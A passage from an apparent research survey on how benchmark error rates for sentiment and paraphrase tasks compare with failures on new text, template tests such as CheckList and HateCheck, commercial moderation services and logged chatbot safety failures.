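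The revised labels did change what models learned. Liu and Soh trained two sizes of DeBERTa on each version of MRPC and tested them on PAWS:

| Training data | F1 on PAWS, base model | F1 on PAWS, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original MRPC | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| Revised MRPC | 50.8 | 55.2 |
| PAWS itself | 92.0 | 94.3 |

The large model trained on the original MRPC seems to have answered "paraphrase" for almost every pair in the PAWS data that Nahum and colleagues used. About 44% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always gave that answer would get an F1 of about 31, close to the model's 30.8, if the reported figure is an average over the two labels.

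MRPC's labels may encourage models to rely on shared words. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation* reports a correlation of about 0.28 between MRPC's labels and how much vocabulary the two sentences share. Real paraphrases tend to share words, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the judges accepted pairs because they looked similar. But if they sometimes did, a model that relied on the same similarity would score well on MRPC and fail on PAWS.

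### Mistakes that automatic searches miss

Many methods for finding wrong labels involve training a model on a dataset, then looking for items where the model confidently predicts a different label. This works when mistakes are rare and scattered, but a model trained on a consistent mistake will repeat it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes this problem in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. The creators never specified some of the boundaries between document types, so the same mistakes recur in the training, validation and test sets. Models trained on the collection assign high confidence to the wrong labels, and its auditors concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. A search that relied on a model fine-tuned on QQP could miss Quora's labelling habits for the same reason.

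A labeller that hasn't seen the dataset's labels avoids part of the problem. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) uses one to check the test labels for a classifier called Laya, whose training and test labels came from the same language model. The independent labeller disagreed with the test labels on 37 items. Measured against the original labels, Laya was wrong on 39.9% of these items and 12.2% of the others. Only about 15 of its 140 errors (11%) therefore involved a disputed label.

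In the 33 disputes over multiple-choice questions, the independent labeller picked the option most easily confused with the original answer 55% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance. The 89% of Laya's errors that were not disputed are probably real, though both labellers could have made the same mistake.

Searches can also flag sound items. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, look for questions on which stronger models do unexpectedly worse than weaker ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method flagged 3.8% of the questions with one family of models and 28.1% with a mixture. The questions were the same both times, so these percentages can't be rates of wrong labels. Hu and colleagues treat a flag only as a reason for someone to check the question.

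Uncaught benchmark errors can spread to other tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that a manual review of flagged items found errors that newer benchmarks had copied from older datasets, sometimes into many variants of one question. Any targeted test that edits benchmark items and keeps their labels can copy errors in the same way. If an SST-2 sentence has the wrong label, a generator that makes 20 harmless edits to it will produce 20 wrong expected outputs, and a model that classifies the edited sentences correctly will appear to fail all 20 tests. Invariance tests avoid this problem because they need no labels.

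## Error on newly collected text

Templates, searches and attacks concentrate on cases that someone expected a model to get wrong. A more direct way to estimate how often a model will fail in use is to collect new text without regard to difficulty, label it and count the model's errors. The evidence on SST-2, QQP and MRPC is less direct, because researchers have mostly tested models on existing datasets from other websites.

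### New samples from similar sources

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several ways of estimating error on seven language tasks. Four of them divide one dataset into training and test parts:

- A standard split is the division that the dataset's publishers supply.
- A random split picks the test items by chance.
- A length-based split puts roughly the longest tenth of the sentences in the test part, so every test sentence is longer than any in training.
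- An adversarial split picks a text at random and tests on its nearest neighbours, so that the test texts are as unlike the training texts as possible.

The researchers compared these estimates with results on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the day after the training tweets.

The tasks differ in how easy they are to guess, so the researchers report how much of a simple baseline's error a model removes. If *p*ₛ is the model's score and *p*_b is the baseline's, the error reduction is

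> *r* = (*p*ₛ − *p*_b) / (1 − *p*_b)

For example, guessing gets 50% right when two answers are equally common. A model that gets 90% right cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%, an 80% reduction.

| Task | Standard | Random | Length-based | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Identifying a word from BERT's encoding of a sentence | 52.0% | 52.7% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
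| Detecting two swapped words from BERT's encoding | 80.0% | 80.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| Writing headlines | 7.3% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Predicting emojis in tweets | – | 12.5% | 19.6% | −4.0% | 9.1% |
| Classifying news by topic | – | 68.1% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Rating translations (size of error, lower is better) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits underestimated error on new samples for all seven tasks, length-based splits for five and adversarial splits for four. The most striking case was detecting swapped words, where BERT removed about 80% of the baseline's error on random splits but only 45% on new samples. If half the sentences contain a swap, those reductions correspond to error rates of about 10% and 27.5%. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that reweighting the old data does not reliably predict error on new text, and recommend testing on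 several independently collected samples.

The two BERT tasks are unusual, though, because both lost more than 20 points between random splits and new samples, while the other four tasks with percentage scores lost between 2.6 and 6.3 points. The new sentences for the BERT tasks came from Project Gutenberg, where most books are old enough to be out of copyright, so the change of source may have been larger than "similar" suggests. Different labelling standards can't explain the drop in detecting swapped words, because a program makes the swaps, so the right answers are known.

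The choice of test data also changed which model scored higher. Removing the last layer of the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score on random splits from 96.2% to 95.2% but raised it on the new sample from 92.7% to 93.0%.

Some of the extra error comes from the passage of time. Two models were trained to write headlines, one on news from 1994–1998 and the other on news from 1999–2003, and both were tested on news from 2004. On a measure of how many word pairs match the real headline, the model trained on older news scored 16.1 and the other scored 20.8, while copying the article's first sentence scored 11.0. One small cause of the difference was that "US" had largely replaced "U.S." in the later headlines.

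None of the seven tasks is SST-2, QQP or MRPC, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on BERT's output instead of fine-tuning BERT. The closest task is emoji prediction, which uses a Twitter dataset built for sentiment analysis. The emoji classifier removed only an eighth of the baseline's error to begin with, so its results are weak evidence about a model that is 93% accurate on SST-2.

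### New questions from Quora

In GLUE's version of QQP, the same question can appear in both the training and test data, in different pairs. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* describes a stricter split, in which no test question appears in training. RoBERTa's error rate was 8.5% on GLUE's split and 15.6% on the stricter one.

The questions come from the same site and have the same labels, so this is better evidence about QQP than a test on another dataset. But the stricter split has about 30% less training data and slightly more balanced classes, and the researchers didn't measure how much each change contributed. Those two differences probably account for some of the near doubling of the error rate, but seem unlikely to account for all of it.

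A site that wants to merge duplicate questions has a harder job than classifying the pairs in QQP, because it must compare each new question with all the earlier ones. The researchers simulated this by scoring models on every possible pair of test questions, about 8.5 billion pairs, of which roughly one in 190,000 was a known duplicate. When they set the models to find a fifth of these duplicates, at most 3.5% of the pairs a model picked were correct.

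At that rate, the model finds about 8,700 duplicates but also matches about 239,000 pairs not labelled by Quora as duplicates. The test part has some 130,000 questions, so each has three or four of these extra matches on average. A few are real duplicates, but many are plainly wrong. One model matched a question about overcoming seasonal affective disorder with one about solving a "puberty problem".

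Although the model's precision is only 3.5%, it wrongly matches only about one non-duplicate pair in 35,000. Even counting the duplicates it misses, its error rate per pair is about 0.003%, far below its error rate on QQP. The QQP error rate is therefore too high as an estimate of how often the model misjudges a pair here, but it doesn't show that the model would be nearly useless for this task. Precision is a much better measure of the model's usefulness here than error rate.

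The researchers attribute the false matches to QQP's training data. Its non-duplicates are mostly pairs of similar questions, so the models had little chance to learn that unrelated questions are not duplicates. The best original model had an average precision of 2.4% across all possible thresholds. A model trained on pairs that its earlier versions had been unsure about reached 32.5%.

### Sentiment models on other reviews

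Gupta and colleagues report more reassuring results for sentiment analysis. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020–2022 and collected 101 pairs of training and test datasets used to study robustness. They fine-tuned 19 models on each training dataset. On 14 pairs, at least one model was over 90% accurate on the original test data and lost no more than 3 points on the paired test dataset. The researchers suggest that these pairs are no longer useful for finding weaknesses.

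For each pair, they list the model that lost the least accuracy. These are some of the results, converted to error rates:

| Training data | Other test data | Model | Held-out error | Error on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | T5-11B | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | T5-11B | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| SST-2 | IMDb reviews | T5-11B | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| IMDb | Tweets | OPT-125M | 10.9% | 18.7% |
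| QQP | Pairs of tweets | OPT-125M | 11.2% | 14.4% |
| QQP | PAWS, Quora part | T5-11B | 7.9% | 49.2% |
| MRPC | PAWS, Wikipedia part | OPT-350M | 31.8% | 51.2% |

T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, has about the same error rate on reviews from outside SST-2 as on SST-2 itself. Its error rate is lower on Yelp, perhaps because a whole review contains more clues than a single sentence. The researchers count Rotten Tomatoes as outside data for SST-2, but the two datasets draw on the same sentences, so good results there don't show how well the model handles new text.

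These are the best results among 19 models, so they show what is possible more than what is typical. The 3-point allowance is also generous for an accurate model, since one with a 5% error rate could make 60% more errors and still meet the standard.

GLUE-X, by Yang and colleagues, reports each model's average error rate on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart. After training on SST-2, BERT-base had an error rate of 10.6%, the smallest GPT-2 had 17.5%, and ELECTRA-large, which is about three times BERT's size, had 5.3%. People given instructions and a few SST-2 examples disagreed with the labels 7.6% of the time. BERT's error rate is thus only 3 percentage points above people's, and that of ELECTRA-large, the best model, is below it.

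Models trained on reviews do less well on other kinds of text. Every model trained on IMDb lost at least 7.8 points when tested on tweets. CheckList's sentiment tests resemble tweets to airlines more than film reviews, so good results on Yelp and Amazon don't show that a model trained on reviews will handle such messages.

DynaSent's error rates don't estimate the error rate on ordinary Yelp sentences, because Potts and colleagues wanted difficult ones. They collected new sentences from Yelp and had five people label each one. They chose half of the sentences using a RoBERTa model trained on SST and several other review datasets, taking sentences from one-star reviews that the model classified as positive and sentences from five-star reviews that it classified as negative. The model's answer differed from the majority label in 47% of cases. The researchers then built the test set so that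 the model would do no better than chance.

DynaSent shows how much SST-2 may leave out. Annotators found no sentiment in about 48% of the sentences in its first-round training data, though the selection method may have raised or lowered this share. A model trained on SST-2 has no label for such sentences. Researchers can't detect this problem with the outside review datasets when they remove the neutral items to match SST-2's labels.

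### Paraphrase models on other pairs

Gupta and colleagues report that nearly all the paraphrase pairs still cause large losses, but they have only three such pairs. Two of them use PAWS, a challenge set, so the only natural test is the one on tweets. The smallest loss on tweets was 3.2 points, just over their limit. They also discarded tweet pairs with a borderline rating, which probably made the test easier.

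Another reason the MRPC result is hard to interpret is that OPT-350M, the model that lost the least accuracy, had learned very little from its training data and so had little accuracy to lose. Its error rate on MRPC itself was 31.8%, hardly better than always answering "paraphrase".

Yang and colleagues took models trained on MRPC and tested them on QQP and on tweets. On a score combining accuracy and F1, BERT-base got 61.8, the best model got 72.7 and people got a provisional 79.3. Models with higher MRPC scores tended to do worse on the QQP and tweet pairs. The researchers suspect that MRPC's small test set is the reason. Even so, MRPC scores would have been little help to a developer choosing between these models.

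The choice of model matters more for QQP than BERT's results alone suggest. After training on QQP, ELECTRA-large scored 77.2 on MRPC and tweets, about 10 points above BERT-base. This is close to 78.5, the lower of the two provisional human scores. If people applying QQP's standard do little better than ELECTRA, much of ELECTRA's remaining error may come from differences between the datasets in what counts as a paraphrase.

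### Do targeted tests predict errors on natural text?

If failure rates on targeted tests predict errors in use, models that fail more of these tests should also make more mistakes on new text, even when their held-out error rates are equal. Gupta and colleagues ran CheckList and the test on tweets with the same 19 models, so they could have checked this for QQP, but they did not compare the two sets of results.

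The result for one of their models suggests that the relationship may be weak. OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, passed only 51% of CheckList's cases, the lowest figure they report, yet it lost the least accuracy when tested on tweets. Larger models may still have made fewer errors on the tweets, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points and still be more accurate.

The eight models that Xing and colleagues tested allow another rough comparison. For sentiment, SST-2 ranks the four models in the same order as Yelp does. CheckList reverses the last two, which are almost tied on Yelp, so its failure rates do not improve on the benchmark's ranking. For paraphrase, XLNet has the lowest failure rate on CheckList but the highest error rate on MRPC, though MRPC's looser standard may explain this. Four models per task are too few for a firm conclusion.

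Repairing the failures that AdaTest found also improved a company's model on independently collected messages, which is some indirect evidence in favour of targeted tests. But a successful repair doesn't show whether a model's earlier failure rate on targeted tests would have predicted its error rate on newly collected text.

A direct test would need many models and a random sample of users' texts with reliable labels. Researchers could then check whether held-out error and targeted-test failure rates together predict a model's error on those texts better than held-out error alone. They could also compare each template's failure rate with the model's error rate on natural sentences of the same kind, but finding those sentences could take a lot of reading. If one tweet in a thousand contrasts a past opinion with a present one, finding 50 examples by random sampling would mean reading about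 50,000 tweets.

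## Reports from commercial systems and testing teams

Companies that sell language software have the data to measure how often customers encounter defects, because customers send them real texts every day. Researchers who have run targeted tests on this software mostly report which defects they found, and rarely how often customers encountered them.

### Three sentiment services

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment suite on the paid services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They got similar results in April 2020. These are some of the failure rates, again from a published selection that favours tests with high ones:

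| Test, with an example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentiment words: "I despised that aircraft." | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Negated negative word: "It isn't a lousy customer service." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Question answered "no": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
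| Different place name in a real tweet | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Random web address or user name added to a real tweet | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |

The result for negation at the end is hard to attribute to a flaw in the test, because a service fails only if it labels the sentence about the plane negative. Random guessing among the three labels would pass about two thirds of the cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues were surprised that BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained on film reviews, did better than services sold for use on social media. They report that this held on almost every test that didn't depend on predicting *neutral*. In the published table, 15 tests accept some answer other than *neutral*, and each research model beats all three services on 11 of them. The comparison slightly favours the research models, because a service that cautiously labels "I used to hate this airline, although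 now I like it" *neutral* fails the case, and a model trained on two labels rarely gives that answer. But caution can't explain the services' failures on sentences with negation at the end.

The place-name test comes closest to ordinary use because it starts from real tweets to airlines. For about one tweet in five, changing the place name changed Google's label, although it should not have. But a customer sends only one version of a tweet, and the test doesn't show which version got the wrong label. Ribeiro and colleagues also give no benchmark error rate for the services, so their results show that the services have defects but not how far a benchmark would understate them.

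### What testers find with and without guidance

Microsoft already tested its service on public benchmarks and on its own collections for negation and emojis. It added new examples whenever its staff or a customer found a bug. Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the team responsible. They explained CheckList without revealing their own tests and helped write the code. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to build about 20. Some of these tests covered things the researchers had not considered, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou", the implied complaint in "I wish it was good", and sentences like "There was no AC", which are negative only if the reader expects air conditioning.

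The team reported many bugs that it had not known about, and said that the session tested even negation much more thoroughly than its own benchmark did. This is good evidence that benchmarks can miss defects, since the team had the motive and the data to find them earlier. However, Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many bugs the team found or how often the service failed. The team might also have found bugs with any other method if it had given the service five hours of fresh attention.

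Their experiment with 18 practitioners addresses that last doubt. Each participant spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP. Six got no further guidance, six got a short list of capabilities to consider, and six got the list and the template software. These are the averages per person:

| | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
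| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug counted as serious if the participant rated it at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical.

Most of the gain came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases per test by 40 but added only 0.7 serious bugs, which is less than the variation between participants. That fits the earlier finding that cases from one template tend to pass or fail together. Ribeiro and colleagues still see a benefit in variety, because some people without templates tested the right skill, such as negation, but tried too few versions to expose the bug.

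The participants judged how bad each bug was without knowing how often Quora's users ask such questions. The number of bugs measures the testers' productivity, as do the failures per minute in AdaTest's user studies.

### Five people test one detector

Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, applied CheckList to an in-house detector of offensive content at Microsoft, a large multilingual model they had fine-tuned on 481,000 examples. Its F1 was 79.9 on a benchmark of 10,000 texts, about a quarter of them offensive. On templates from one annotator, its failure rate ranged from 6% for requests about drugs, self-harm and similar subjects to 59% for offensive sentences with two typos.

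Bhatt and colleagues asked for templates that produce only offensive text, so the fair comparison is with the offensive texts in the benchmark. The detector missed 19.9% of those texts and failed 38.0% of the annotator's cases, nearly twice the rate. But four more annotators wrote suites from the same guidelines, and the detector failed 20.1%, 28.2%, 26.4% and 34.1% of their cases. A company that had hired only the annotator whose suite gave the 20.1% failure rate would have seen almost no gap between the benchmark and the tests.

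The suites also disagree about where the detector is weak. Here are its failure rates on three of them:

| Kind of offensive text | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "Gandhi was not honest" | 32–46% | 2.6% | 18.3% |
| Violence | 18.7% | 0.2% | 21.0% |
| Drugs, self-harm and similar subjects | 6.0% | 28.3% | – |

A developer who saw only the first suite would work on negation first and drugs last, but in the second suite drugs and self-harm are the most urgent problem. The expected answers are also debatable. People may well disagree about whether the sentence about Gandhi is offensive, and the annotators said such judgements vary with a person's background and beliefs.

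Bhatt and colleagues then added about 50,000 sentences from the first annotator's templates to the training data. The failure rate fell from 38.0% to 4.0% on that annotator's remaining cases and by 7 to 23 percentage points on the other four suites, but F1 on the benchmark went from 79.9 to 79.8. They conclude that the benchmark contained too few such examples for the improvement to affect the score.

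The gains on other people's templates support that conclusion, but a detector could also improve on all five suites by flagging more short sentences of any kind. The suites contain no harmless sentences, so they can't measure false positives. Precision on the benchmark was 79.8% before and 80.2% after, which counts against a general rise in false positives, but they may still have risen on the kinds of sentence that the benchmark lacks.

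The annotators wrote five to seven templates in an hour, and a full suite of 18 to 25 took them between half a working day and two days. They found it hard to start from scratch and could not tell which templates were useful without seeing the model's answers. Retraining the model required more computing.

### Subsets of a company's own data

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-hour session with Salesforce's sentiment team that gave the team fewer surprises. A team member supplied evaluation data and access to the model, and one of the researchers ran the tests. They mostly divided the team's data into subsets, such as texts that mention a particular topic, rather than writing templates.

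The team was mainly worried about bias and had already studied how the model handled mentions of race, gender and religion. The researchers checked nine of these identity words and found no drop in performance, but performance fell by up to 18% on some topics. It also fell by 6% when they simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public sentiment dataset.

In total, the model did significantly worse on 12 of 172 subsets. (VentureBeat reported 16, perhaps by adding the four types of edit.) Even if no subset were harder than average, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would flag about nine by chance. Goel and colleagues give neither the sizes of the subsets nor the test they used, so it is hard to say how many of the 12 differences are real.

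Subsets have one advantage over templates, because they come from data the company already holds. If that data resembles its customers' texts, the company can count how often each topic occurs and use those counts to calculate how much a weakness matters.

### Moderation tools

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) included the harmless sentences that the offensive-content suites lacked. The researchers interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote tests for 29 behaviours. Each harmless case is a small edit of a hateful one. Five people labelled every case. If fewer than four agreed with the expected label for a case, the researchers dropped the template that produced it. That left 3,728 cases.

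They ran the suite on Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020, and on SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat, a month later. Converted to failure rates, the results include these:

| Kind of text | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement of hatred for a group | Hateful | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Negated hate: "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 96.2% | 3.8% |
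| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Not hateful | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| **All hateful cases** | | **10.5%** | **91.0%** |
| **All harmless cases** | | **51.8%** | **13.4%** |

SiftNinja labels most text harmless, including nearly all plain statements of hatred, so its low failure rate on negated hate does not show that it handles negation correctly. A test suite in which every case had the same correct label could have made either tool look excellent.

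Some of these failure rates depend on the score threshold. Röttger and colleagues classified a text as hateful if its Perspective score was above 50%, but each website chooses its own threshold. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer harmless texts but miss more hate.

The interviews provide some evidence that these failures occur in practice. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote a hateful remark to criticise it. But they were describing moderation in general and didn't say how often this happens.

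For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues queried five commercial services in 2024, including Perspective, and found similar problems. The services still flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in a dataset of long online comments, but 75.4% of those in a partly machine-generated dataset of hate expressed without slurs.

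Hartmann and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied how much use each service gets, but they cite a figure of 500 million requests a day for Perspective in 2021. Neither study measured how many requests quote hate to condemn it. If one in 10,000 did, the 84.4% error rate HateCheck found at the 50% threshold would mean about 42,000 wrong flags a day. If one in 100 did, it would mean about 4.2 million.

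### Tests compared with logged failures

Some recent reports start from failures in use. In 2025, Anthropic traced a decline in the quality of its Claude models' answers to three infrastructure bugs. InfoQ (2025) reports that one bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic admitting that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The frequency of failures is known here, but the cause was faulty infrastructure, which tests of language skills are not designed to find.

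*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents in which a system of AI agents failed and no usable warning reached anyone. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of them. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that about 70% of such failures were discovered by a person reading the output as a user would. Because the collection consists largely of failures the tests missed, it can't show what proportion of all failures the tests would catch.

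OpenAI has published a more direct comparison. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared a targeted suite called Challenging Prompts with ChatGPT conversations logged after each model's release. The suite consists of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These are some results for GPT-5.4:

| Type of forbidden output | Failure rate on the suite | Logged failures per 100,000 replies | Suite rate ÷ logged rate |
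|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

The suite's failure rate for violence is two and a half times its rate for sexual content, but in the logs sexual content was eight times as common as violence. No single "testing compression" factor, such as Musa and Ackerman proposed, could convert the suite's rates into the logged rates. The suite also missed extremism failures entirely, recording none in any of the four models compared, while the logged rate rose almost sixfold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

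A suite could still be useful if its failure rate rose and fell with the logged rate. Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the logged rate of a type of forbidden output changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The suite correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven. In three of the other six, all for extremism, the suite's failure rate stayed at zero, so it was right in seven of the ten cases in which it predicted any change.

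Replaying real conversations worked better, predicting the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. In this method, researchers take conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the new model write one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. However, one GPT-5.4 prediction was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming that rates would stay the same did about as well overall for that model.

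The ratios in the table shouldn't be applied to CheckList's templates, because Challenging Prompts is open to Bowman's objection to test sets made of failures. Also, another AI model judged which logged replies broke the rules, and users may not have noticed or minded all of these failures.

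## The same tests on successive and larger models

Many of the failure rates so far come from BERT, RoBERTa and other models released in 2018 or 2019. If the gap between benchmarks and targeted tests is limited to that generation, it should disappear when someone runs the same tests on newer models.

Bowman warns that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. One example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They added distracting sentences to the passages, which misled the models but not people. A prize-winning paper from 2020 cited this as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang's models predated modern pretraining. Bowman compares their best model with two later ones, on a score where 100 is perfect:

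| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | With distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

In the two years to 2019, the shortfall on the altered passages fell by about half, from 61 points to 31. The shortfall on the original passages fell from 19 points to 11, so the shortfall on the altered passages was still about three times as large. The old failure rate was badly out of date, but the gap between the two kinds of test had not closed.

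Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. Five studied only BERT, and none studied a model released after summer 2019. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and two years at another conference later in 2021. Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time, but points out that newer models can often be swapped in with little effort. Doing so can change the results a lot. On one small test of commonsense reasoning, BERT does slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, from 2020, gets 96% right.

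### Fine-tuned models of different sizes

Gupta and colleagues ran 53 CheckList tests on 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on QQP. All the models got about 89% or more of the held-out pairs right, but their accuracy on the CheckList cases was much lower, in one case only 51%. The models exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests and fell below 60% on 15–35% of them.

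The gap that Ribeiro and colleagues found in BERT and RoBERTa therefore also exists in much larger models trained on the same data. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off well below 100% accuracy. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points from one model size to the next larger one. The newer 13-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Tülu 2 did no better than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

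On seven tests, covering five capabilities, no model got more than 60% of the cases right. All the models learned the task from the same QQP pairs, so if those pairs lack examples of some construction, a larger model doesn't see any either. Adding examples may help more than using a larger model. Malon and colleagues repaired most of BERT's failures on five QQP tests with only ten examples per test.

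Every model may also fail a test because the test's expected answers are wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a labelling mistake in the released suite. If Gupta and colleagues used the uncorrected labels, this mistake could explain one of the seven, since a model that always gave the right answer would fail every case.

### General-purpose models on template tests

A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o can classify text without fine-tuning on SST-2 or QQP. The user describes the task in a prompt, and the model writes an answer. Xing and colleagues tested four models of this kind, all released by 2024. These are some of their failure rates:

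| Source of cases | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | | |
| Human-written templates | 1.87% | 2.16% | 17.97% | 18.68% |
| Human structures, AI templates | 2.48% | 7.72% | 4.41% | 30.93% |
| AI structures and templates | 2.52% | 10.86% | 4.39% | 13.54% |
| Human-written templates after AutoTestForge's processing | 30.45% | 37.38% | 31.50% | 42.00% |
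| **Paraphrase** | | | | |
| Human-written templates | 25.16% | 6.48% | 28.13% | 50.94% |
| AI structures and templates | 31.37% | 27.66% | 27.38% | 19.91% |
| Human-written templates after AutoTestForge's processing | 28.31% | 19.05% | 33.28% | 57.23% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o fail about 2% of the sentiment cases from human-written templates, compared with 4.83% for RoBERTa and 13.29% for BERT. The two GPT models' failure rates are less than half RoBERTa's held-out error rate on SST-2, so these templates no longer reveal a large defect in the best models tested.

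The Llama results are harder to explain. The larger model fails almost as many human-written cases as the smaller one, yet it fails only about 4% of the cases from either set of AI-written templates. The prompt may be part of the reason. One line of the prompt specifies the label "positive-1" or "neutral-0", while another specifies a choice between negative and positive, and models may have handled this contradiction differently.

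A more serious problem is that the paraphrase prompt asks whether two sentences are "semantically similar", while the tests require the model to separate questions that need different answers. A model that calls a question about Mary the teacher similar to one about Mary the accredited teacher has followed the prompt but fails the case. GPT-4o apparently applied a stricter standard than the prompt required, at least on the human-written templates. The other models' failure rates include both real mistakes and answers that were correct for the prompt as worded.

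AutoTestForge's processing raises GPT-4o's failure rate on sentiment from about 2% to 37%, which is higher than RoBERTa's 29.30% on the same suite. GPT-4o did not vote on which cases to keep, but the filtering and adversarial attacks also raise the failure rates of models that did not vote. As a model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its reported failures, so a suite that was useful for testing DistilBERT may be of little use for testing GPT-4o.

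### What a prompt leaves out

Fine-tuning on QQP also teaches a model how Quora's labellers drew the line between duplicates and non-duplicates. A prompted model has only the user's description to go on. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken (2025), in *SALSA*, give results that show how much this matters. They prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the validation parts of all three datasets, first with an instruction alone and then with ten worked examples. SALSA is their own fine-tuning method, which represents each label by a single word or symbol and compares the probabilities that the model gives them. Converted to error rates, the results are:

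| | SST-2 | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction only | 5.1% | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction and ten examples | 3.9% | 18.5% | 22.8% |
| Fine-tuned with SALSA | 2.9% | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 3.6% | 7.8% | 9.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B has about 200 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large, but without fine-tuning it makes more than twice as many errors on QQP and MRPC. On SST-2, their scores are within 1.5 points of each other. Most people would largely agree on which reviews are favourable, so a short instruction conveys most of what SST-2's labels require. What counts as a paraphrase depends much more on convention, and ten examples are too few to convey that convention.

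The QQP figure is close to what a careful person might get, since the reviewer in Dadashov and colleagues' blind check disagreed with Quora's labels about as often. Some of Llama's errors are surely real, but the benchmark doesn't distinguish them from reasonable disagreements with Quora. The held-out error rate can hide defects in a fine-tuned model, which has learned the dataset's quirks, and exaggerate them in a prompted model, which hasn't.

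Whether those disagreements matter depends on the user. Quora wants pages merged by its own standard, so for Quora an 18.6% error rate is a real problem. Someone who wants to know whether Llama can tell two questions apart first needs to check which answer is right. The error rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. Michail and colleagues nearly doubled Llama 3 8B's error rate on MRPC by changing how the prompt described a paraphrase.

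A classifier can score below a dataset's original method even when the prompt includes the dataset's own label definitions. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tests Jev, a classifier that works from a written description of the labels, on 46 test sets from published papers. The prompts quote each paper's label definitions word for word. On HateXplain, a three-label hate speech dataset, Jev's F1 averaged 55.6 across the labels, compared with 56.0 for a prompted language model and 64.0 for the original paper's method.

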